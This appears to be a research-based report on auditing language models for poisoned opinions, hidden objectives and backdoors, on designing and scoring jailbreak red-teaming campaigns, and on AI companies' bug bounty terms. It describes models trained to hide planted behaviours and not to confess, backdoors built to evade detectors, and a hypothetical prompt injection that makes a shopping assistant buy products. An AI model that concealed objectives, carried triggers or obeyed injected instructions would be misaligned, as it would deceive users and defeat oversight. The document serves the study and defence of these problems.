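Smaller shifts take many more answers to detect, because the formula squares the difference. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 answers per model. With 50 answers per model, the number of questions in each of Draganov and colleagues' opinion tests, a tester could reliably detect only shifts of about 26 points or more from an even split. The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A model asked the same question 385 times tends to repeat itself, so the tester should vary the questions.

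All this is manageable for a tester who already suspects Brindlemoor. An auditor who suspects tampering but doesn't know which subject may have been targeted has to test many, and at the 5% significance level, 1,000 untampered subjects will produce about 50 false alarms. If the list also includes one poisoned subject, the auditor has an 80% chance of flagging it, but fewer than 2% of the alarms will be genuine.

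If the auditor retests the flagged subjects with fresh answers, chance alone will flag only two or three of the 50 again. But the first pass has already taken 770,000 answers, and retesting cannot remove alarms that have a real but innocent cause, such as a preference for a brand that the model learned from ordinary reviews. Neither the first pass nor retesting helps if the poisoned subject isn't on the list, or if the opinion appears only after a trigger.

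### What testers find by chatting

In the best-known blind exercise, run in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. They then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Testers had varying degrees of access to the model. Lamerton and Roger note that tools for inspecting the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

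Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Several behaviours were opinions, including a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about laws regulating AI. The investigator questioned each model in 16 runs and could make ten guesses after each run.

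With chat access alone, the investigator got one of its ten guesses right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model many fragments of raw text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, which sometimes brought out traces of the training material. On the easiest version of the model sceptical of AI laws, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and 15 of 16 with this tool. But on the models the researchers had made hardest to audit, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

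*AuditBench* probably makes auditing look easier than it is. It allows a generous ten guesses, and because all 56 models had something planted in them, it measures misses but not false alarms.

Lamerton and Roger tested how much the auditor's prior knowledge matters. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users to commit extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only if the users already held extreme views that would benefit him. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and almost never otherwise. The auditors had five different levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the condition.

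Fixed sets of chat-style tests found nothing at the first three levels, even at the third, where the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the politician, the tests detected the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts. An automated auditor given full details drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untampered model, because its prompts were so leading.

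Testing every combination of 100 politicians and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger therefore think auditors would have to start with the combinations most likely to reveal tampering.

In a third set of experiments, reported in *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for Fanta in one small model and for owls in another. The Fanta model named the drink in half of its answers to relevant questions, so anyone who thought to ask about soft drinks would have noticed. An automated auditor, told to look for a preference but not which one, identified Fanta in 33% of sessions and owls in 37%. In about a quarter of sessions, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted.

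If an auditor ran ten independent sessions and accepted any bias that came up at least once, they would have about a 94% chance of reporting the nuclear bias. Talaei and colleagues therefore counted the share of sessions in which the auditor found the right answer. That works in an experiment, where the researchers know what they planted, but a real auditor doesn't have the answer to check against.

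Testers can get better results on a narrower task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated test for factors that influence a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. The test detected 34 of 40 secret biases. However, the researchers had created these biases by instructing the model to apply and hide them, and a bias planted through training might behave differently.

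### What the training data can show

Testers who can read the training data may find poisoned data before a model is trained on it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI system rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

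The poison in that experiment encouraged extreme acts, so it was fairly conspicuous. Praise for a country is much harder to spot. Draganov and colleagues tried several filters on their data. One, which looked for unusual clusters of meaning, removed 68% of the poisoned turkey prompts and wrongly removed 1% of the clean ones. The same filter caught only 6% of the handmade prompts about the United Kingdom, probably because ordinary training data mentions the United Kingdom about 20 times as often as turkeys, so extra mentions stand out less.

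In another of their attacks, the poisoned examples never openly referred to the target. A model that had been told to love the target wrote them, and its preference carried over to the model trained on its answers. No filter removed more than 16% of these examples, compared with 10% for random deletion.

Filters also raise false alarms when the data changes. Draganov and colleagues set a word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean examples, then ran it on a different clean dataset, used to teach models to refuse harmful requests. It flagged 77.6% of those examples. The filter correctly detected unusual data, but developers often have good reasons to include such data.

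Hughes and colleagues argue that testers should not assume they will see the poisoned data, since an attacker inside the company could delete it after training, and an outside auditor may never receive the training data.

### What the model's internals can show

A tester who has a model's weights can search for a trigger directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants searched five models, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Besides the weights, entrants had a public dataset and a program that scored how harmful an answer was. They also knew what the triggers did, and late in the contest the organisers gave hints about how the triggers were written. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, and the prize money totalled $7,000.

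Some entrants came close to identifying the triggers. One found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. But the two best entries relied on comparing the five models to find tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually. A real auditor would rarely have several related models poisoned in different ways. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong.

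For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. This was a success because the contest scored harm, but an investigator with the same result would have found a new jailbreak and still not known what the attacker had planted.

Hughes and colleagues ran into the same problem with a few hundred backdoored models. Their testers had the weights and knew the attacker's aim, but not the training data. Two versions of a standard search method recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time because they kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A third method, which measured how strongly each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered it 42% of the time.

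They conclude that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim, partly because models are full of harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. An instruction to reply in Spanish, for example, is a short cue that changes everything after it, so a search for such cues would turn up countless harmless ones.

That conclusion looks too strong for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without information about the trigger or the attacker's aim. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on it. A fixed output is also easier to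 recognise than an opinion, which a model can express in many ways.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers without running the model. A statistic calculated from the weights identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed on all 16 backdoors designed to evade it, and these were no less effective as attacks. This failure is the best evidence for Hughes and colleagues' pessimism, since a determined attacker would test an attack against every published detector.

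Other methods produce clues to a backdoor's trigger rather than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to a marker about deployment. The method produced a group of phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

For opinions, the most promising of these methods is the one *Distill to Detect* is named after. The tester needs the suspect model's output probabilities and a copy of the original model it was made from. The tester attaches a very small trainable component to the original and trains it to imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learns the strongest consistent one, which in these experiments was the planted preference.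 With the component attached, the original model expresses that preference much more openly than the suspect does.

When the automated auditor questioned the altered models, it identified the planted preference for Fanta in 100% of sessions and the one for owls in 70%, without being given the topic in advance. The rates were lower on a second model family, at 47% and 40%, up from 8% and 12%. Talaei and colleagues planted both preferences by training one model to match another's output probabilities. They warn that the auditing method may work less well on ordinary data poisoning and on broader biases such as political framing.

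### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test can rule out only the tampering it was able to detect. If 30 answers show no sign of a planted opinion, the model could still express one in nearly 10% of its answers to those prompts. More answers would narrow that range, but only for the subjects and wording the tester tried. Testers also have no realistic chance of finding a trigger by luck. The models in the 2024 contest had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token strings.

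A test that finds no tampering is more informative if the tester has shown that the same method detects similar opinions planted on purpose in the same kind of model, and has reported both false alarms and misses. Even then, a method that has worked every time can fail once somebody designs an attack to evade it, as Khilar's results show.

Ordinary bug bounties, which give outsiders only chat access, are poorly suited to finding poisoning. One forbidden answer is enough to prove a jailbreak, but a tester who suspects that a model has been poisoned to favor Brindlemoor needs hundreds of answers, a twin model or a good set of matched brands for comparison, and a way to rule out an innocent explanation. The chat techniques that worked best in *AuditBench* bypassed the conversation format, which consumer products don't normally allow. The developer has the training data, the weights and usually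 earlier versions of the model, and it would have to share some of these with outsiders before a reward for finding poisoning could do much good.

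## How is a campaign of adversarial prompts designed and scored?

Before a campaign starts, its organisers choose a harm to test, a system to attack, the people or programs that will attack it, and what will count as success. Afterwards they usually report the share of attempts that succeeded, or the hours testers spent without succeeding. Both figures depend so much on the campaign's design that results from different campaigns are hard to compare. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic system without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, according to CNAS, UK AISI found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

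### The harm and the system

The type of harm tested can greatly change the result. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a red-team researcher at UK AISI, described a model that took the institute's team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had built special protection against the biological requests. This helps explain why a company's report can make a model look very secure while people on social media post its toxic answers.

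Organisers also have to define what counts as harmful. In cybersecurity the same request can come from a criminal or from someone defending a network, so Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block two of them: prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as writing software that exploits a flaw. They let through many lower-risk requests, so a tester who gets help with one has not shown that the safeguards failed.

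The model must also be able to do the tasks when nothing stops it. Otherwise, a failed attack might only show that the model lacked the skill. For the tests described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete.

Testers may attack the finished product or one layer of it. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could examine others separately. Such access is a good way to find weaknesses, but a criminal would not have it and might need much longer to find the same ones.

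### Who attacks, and who writes the prompts

Experts and members of the public tend to find different flaws, partly because organisers give them different amounts of time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known exercises. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to look for harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. In two of the exercises, experts worked for six or seven months before the model's release.

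Organizers can also use rewards to steer testers toward particular kinds of attack. Cunningham and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, so midway through their series of campaigns they raised payments for attacks that worked on many questions and cut payments for narrower ones.

People or other models can write the prompts. In 20 of the 104 research papers Feffer and colleagues surveyed, people did the work by hand, and in another 42 they had help from AI, typically to write test prompts or judge the answers. Models can produce far more prompts than people can, but the programs that judge the answers are trained on existing datasets and may miss kinds of harm those datasets leave out.

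The attacker's ability to adapt after a failure probably matters more than who writes the first prompt. One outside partner tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. UK AISI's testers, who could develop their own attack, got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. Both results appear in the same Anthropic document. A fixed set of old attacks is still useful for checking that earlier repairs hold, and OpenAI used one this way for GPT-6 Astra before running new rounds of automated attacks.

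AI systems can adapt too. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. It could continue for up to 400 turns and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7 with its ordinary safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This comparison is more informative than most because the attacker and tasks stayed the same, but it can't show what a better attacker would achieve.

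### What counts as success

A model that stops refusing may still give a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with advanced science questions. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A campaign that counted every non-refusal as a success would treat both attacks as equally serious.

Cunningham and colleagues scored how much useful detail an attacker obtained. They first collected answers to the test questions from a model without safeguards, and had language models turn these into a grading rubric for each question. An AI grader then checked how many points on the rubric an attacker's answer covered. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of the unprotected model's answer.

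In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier paper on the same kind of defence, the grader is instructed to consider whether an answer uses key terms in the right context, shows technical understanding, and offers concrete steps. This is much better than looking for a refusal, but an answer could satisfy the grader and still contain an error that would ruin the procedure. A correct answer could also lose marks for taking a different approach from the unprotected model's. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such AI graders are.

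The threshold for a universal jailbreak also varies. In a 2025 account quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic described an exercise in which an attack had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but their headline result refers to attacks that work on all eight. Testers found one attack that worked on at least six of the eight. The paper calls it a "high-risk vulnerability", but it seems to be a universal jailbreak under the majority definition.

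Developers have reason to care most about attacks that work broadly. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that needing a new jailbreak for each would make the work slow and expensive. If a task takes 50 steps and a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working at each one, the attacker would get through all 50 without a block only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). An attacker who can retry blocked steps would do far better, so organisers need to decide whether testers may retry too.

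Testers and companies can disagree about whether an attack passed. Cunningham and colleagues gave entrants practice questions with their rubrics, which improved the submissions and probably prevented some disputes. The paper describes no way for entrants to appeal a grade. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the grading and published the result, so an outside judge, such as UK AISI in the Gray Swan challenge, would make the result more credible.

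Graders can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Of the 104 papers in Feffer and colleagues' survey, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, so two careful graders could reach different verdicts on the same answer. Another 19 dealt only with harms on which people broadly agree, such as leaking private information.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

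An attack success rate means little until the organisers define an attempt, which could be one message, a whole conversation, or one prompt tried on one question. The rate also depends on which safeguards were running. OpenAI reported that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rates were 8.5% and 41%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals, and its safety classifiers should stop some of the remaining requests.

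A low rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. At 4.4%, an attacker would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

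Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose testers have 100 different prompts for getting a shopping assistant to write fake customer testimonials. If each prompt works once in every 100 tries, the average success rate is 1%, and anyone patient will eventually succeed with any of them. The average is also 1% if one prompt works every time and the other 99 never work, but then repeating a failed prompt is useless and anyone who learns the working one needs only a single try. Organisers can distinguish these cases by running each prompt many times and reporting its success rate separately.

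Real attackers may also lose their accounts. OpenAI expects frequent refusals and bans to hinder anyone who needs repeated help with a biological weapon. If testers can continue after hundreds of blocked requests, their results may overstate what one person with one account could do. Bans would have less effect on a group with many accounts.

### What zero successes show

Even when every attempt fails, the true success rate could be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no successes in n attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n.

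For the 198,000 attempts in the January 2026 result, the bound is 0.0015%, or one success in 66,000. But the original paper gives several reasons not to rely on that number.

The 198,000 attempts were individual queries. A tester may send hundreds of queries while refining one idea, and they will all fail if the idea is hopeless. A single query also could not be a universal jailbreak, which required good answers to eight questions. Hours are a more natural unit. By the same formula, the estimated 1,736 hours of testing are compatible with one universal jailbreak about every 580 hours. Counting people may be better still. If 200 people tried and all failed, up to 1.5% of similar people might succeed, or 150 out of 10,000.

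The formula also holds only if future attackers resemble the testers. Bounty participants testing an earlier version of Anthropic's defence made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions, which gives an upper bound of about one success in 190,000 queries. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bound may have been accurate for the bounty's participants, but it didn't predict what the experts could do.

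Small counts also make comparisons between systems uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call the January system their most robust because testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the version before it. If the new system were no better than that version, testers would still find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the oldest system in the paper, where testers found 13 in 695,000 queries, they would do so about 12% of the time. The new system may well be stronger, but these counts are weak evidence of it. The company also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions partway through the series, which makes the systems harder to compare.

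### Comparing the hours

The table sets the January result beside the testing of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

| System and harm | Testers | Effort | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with new classifiers; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty participants | About 1,736 hours; 198,000 queries | One attack on at least six of eight questions, none on all eight | Cunningham and colleagues |
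| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's; cyberattacks | Public bounty participants | About 1,000 hours; 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task, none universal | Anthropic |
| Fable 5; cyberattacks | Vetted bounty participants | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks | Anthropic |
| Fable 5; cyberattacks | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks | Anthropic |
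| GPT-5.5; cyberattacks | UK AISI | Six hours | A universal jailbreak | OpenAI |

Most of the 1,000 hours of outside testing before Fable 5's launch were spent on a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic fitted it with the same classifier and a similar probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. If the attempts were independent, the 100,000 on Opus 4.8 would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below 0.003%. The 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 itself would put it only below 0.15%, a bound 50 times weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems differ and that participants could not automate their attacks through its programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker would want to do.

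Other specialists had mixed results, mostly testing a similar stand-in. Trajectory Labs found one approach that got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. UK AISI could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete long tasks, but its testing was still under way at release. Within days of release, researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, which led to its temporary withdrawal.

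The GPT-5.5 finding was more serious because the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error, so the six-hour figure applies only to earlier safeguards.

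The two campaigns in the table tested different harms, UK AISI's staff break safeguards professionally, and attack methods improved between the campaigns, so the results don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are hundreds of times stronger than OpenAI's. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and CNAS thinks this made jailbreaks easier to find. AISI also warned that its time on Fable 5 should not be used to compare that model with others, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

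The time needed to break a model is more useful to know when the same team attacks one model after another. Davies, who calls time a rough measure, compared two models released six months apart. UK AISI broke the first in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. That is progress, although the institute had still broken every model it had tried by then. Such comparisons may understate how much safeguards have improved, because the attackers also gain experience over time.

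### Public contests

Contests bring in people a company would never think to hire. For example, the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

The early contests were short or simple by current standards. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, organisers let the public test models from several developers, but each person could complete only one task. In HackAPrompt, a competition from the same year, the entrants acted as the red team. Such contests can show that many people are able to break a model, but they give entrants little reason to spend days trying to elicit a difficult harm.

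Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 required more persistence. Its 339 active participants sent over 300,000 messages to a model protected by the first version of the classifiers, trying to pass eight levels. Four participants passed them all, one using what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. If Anthropic had stopped after the first 200 participants, it might easily have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

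Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, told Kahn that contestants broke models from every company in the first competition. Chinese open models often fell within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Using results from a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, Davies found that more capable models resisted attack only slightly better. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness, and Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards.

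Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest yet, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injections in material such as web pages and forum posts. The company released new scenarios each week until November 2. It built simulated environments so that a successful attack would do no real damage, and required a human to supervise any AI agent an entrant used. Anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent faced a ban from this and future contests.

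These contests demand more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson said that fewer people can now do the work, and that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. A future fall in successful attacks could therefore mean that the models are stronger or that the best attackers have lost interest. The sponsors of the prizes were the AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Their money makes large contests possible but gives the companies being tested some influence over which harms get attention.

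### Whether red teaming can provide assurance

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming is too loosely defined to reassure regulators or the public. The six exercises they studied differed in purpose, access, attackers and reporting. All six revealed harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Specific examples were published for only three, and the full cost was disclosed for none. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

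Their evidence comes from public documents, and they accept that companies may do more in private. In every case they examined, red teaming exposed harms that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They mainly criticise how people use the results, and they offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the version of the model, the threat, the attackers' resources, the standard for success, and who must fix what the testers find.

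Recent work answers much of this. Cunningham and colleagues state which systems they tested, how they graded answers, what access testers had and how they estimated the hours. Their paper is detailed enough that a reader can see it defines a universal jailbreak in two different ways. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025 and an example safety case for such safeguards in May. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. To make one, a developer must state exactly what a red-team result is supposed to prove, so critics can challenge the reasoning as well as the test.

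Better protocols can support narrow claims, such as that a given group of people failed to break a given system in a given number of hours, but they don't determine what result should prevent a release. Anthropic came closer to a usable standard when it wrote that it expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testers can check that claim, but it doesn't cover how much harm an attacker could do after those days, and the company would have to keep retesting it as attack methods improve.

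## What do AI companies' bug bounties pay for, and on what terms?

The largest rewards go to people who find ordinary security flaws in AI companies' software. Most of the big companies also pay for prompt injections that harm somebody other than the tester, but not for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but only for accepted testers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

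### From bias bounties to biology

Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggested in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that AI developers try paying for reports of bias and safety problems, as software companies already did for security bugs. Twitter ran the best-known early trial in 2021. It released the program it had used to crop photos for previews and asked entrants to show how the program could harm people. The $3,500 first prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, who generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and found that making a face younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned tended to raise the program's score. Every entrant had the same program, so anyone could check the result by running it again. Companies seldom give bounty hunters that kind of access to a large language model.

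OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. It paid for security flaws, not for bad answers. A 2024 version of the rules offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000, and nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI put that exclusion under a warning in capitals to stop and not skim over it, which suggests that many people were submitting jailbreaks anyway. Google published criteria for AI bugs in October 2023 that also excluded jailbreaks. The programme that became Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* started the same month.

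Anthropic and OpenAI later began paying for jailbreaks through separate, closed programmes. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025, and the current programme pays up to $35,000. OpenAI offered $25,000 in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and raised that to $50,000 in July 2026, when it turned a series of short contests into a permanent private programme.

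### The programmes in late 2026

Most of the terms in the table come from the companies' own pages. The amounts for OpenAI's security bounty come from Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 without naming a top reward, and the $7,500 figure comes from Quinn's report on the launch for the news site DIGIT. Google's amounts come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

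| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Proof required | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in software such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public | A flaw OpenAI can validate; a reliable demonstration earns more | Confidential until OpenAI authorises release (2024 rules) |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | The public | A hijack must work at least 50% of the time | Broadly the security bounty's rules |
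| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Defeating a preset biosafety challenge | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | Non-disclosure agreement, covering even fixed flaws |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks | Nothing | Anyone | No standard announced | No non-disclosure agreement |
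| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak data or steal a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public | A report Google can reproduce | Reasonable notice before publication |
| Microsoft Copilot Bounty | Security flaws in Copilot that affect other users | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | The public | A flaw reproducible on the latest version | Coordinated disclosure |
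| xAI bug bounty | Security flaws that affect users or staff | $20,000 | The public | A reproducible demonstration and a severity score; video alone is not enough | None in its posted guidelines |

Meta also pays for some AI flaws, but it limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). xAI's guidelines were due to expire in June 2026, so the company may have replaced them. It may also have a new name, since Axios called the maker of the Grok chatbot "SpaceXAI" in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* in July 2026.

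Testers can normally expect less than the headline amounts. OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It reserves the $100,000 base reward for exceptional findings, and a tester can reach $172,000 only with bonuses, some of which depend on a five-tier loyalty scheme. The amount can also depend on the product. SecurityWeek reported that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account through Gemini or Search, but up to $15,000 for the same attack through AI Studio, its tool for developers.

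Both biology programmes screen people before letting them test. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic accepts only people who can show relevant past work. When Anthropic ran its programme by invitation in 2025, it said it wanted to give every submission timely feedback. Anthropic gives accepted testers free use of a copy of its latest model with its current classifiers running. Testers agree that the company may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

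The programmes open to someone with no track record therefore mostly pay for other things. For example, a newcomer who finds a universal jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks can report it to Anthropic without signing anything, but Anthropic will pay them nothing. A universal jailbreak for biology might have earned them tens of thousands of dollars if they had been in the private programme.

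### One report, from submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction on a shopping site can make Microsoft's Copilot order Brindlemoor coffee for a user who only asked it to compare brands. Microsoft's published rules show roughly how the company would treat such a report.

Microsoft requires researchers to test with a personal account and submit reports through its portal, with a description of the attack and steps for reproducing it. The steps must include the conversation's ID number, which Copilot displays in response to a typed command. Anthropic has similar rules for its security bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. Testers register with an email address from HackerOne and add their username to their web requests, which helps Anthropic investigate and confirm their reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business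 days.

Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is in scope and new. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the person who wrote it. The coffee report passes because the victim is another shopper. It could still fail if the flaw is already public, or if Microsoft is working on a broad fix for that kind of flaw. Anthropic has a similar rule. In May 2026, it was redesigning how its programming tool, Claude Code, asks permission before running commands, and it warned that it would probably close reports of ways around the permission prompt as duplicates, so a tester could report a real, unfixed flaw and not be paid.

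Anthropic pays only the first person to send a reproducible report, and it pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Duplicates are harder to judge in a language model than in ordinary software, where engineers can usually establish that two bugs come from the same faulty line. If ten differently worded instructions all make an assistant buy coffee, the company has to decide whether they exploit one flaw or ten.

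Staff now also have to get through many worthless reports. Anthropic closes AI-written or scanner-generated reports that turn out to be false or merely theoretical, and it requires a working demonstration with every submission. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, after a steep rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. The company had praised AI for finding bugs for much of the year, as Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. That bounty is separate from Google's AI programme, but any bounty has the same problem when reports take almost no effort to produce.

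A report that passes triage goes to someone who tries to reproduce the flaw. Brown and Jaycox, who worked on Google's programme, write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that this often fails. Even a well-written report with a clear video may not be enough, because closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and further training can make a flaw disappear and then return. If the flaw doesn't appear, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only once in a hundred tries and they should keep trying.

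In July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard sent Axios a video of a jailbreak that made Grok produce prohibited images. When Axios journalists tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could easily be true. A company that required its own staff to reproduce the behaviour within a few tries would have rejected the report.

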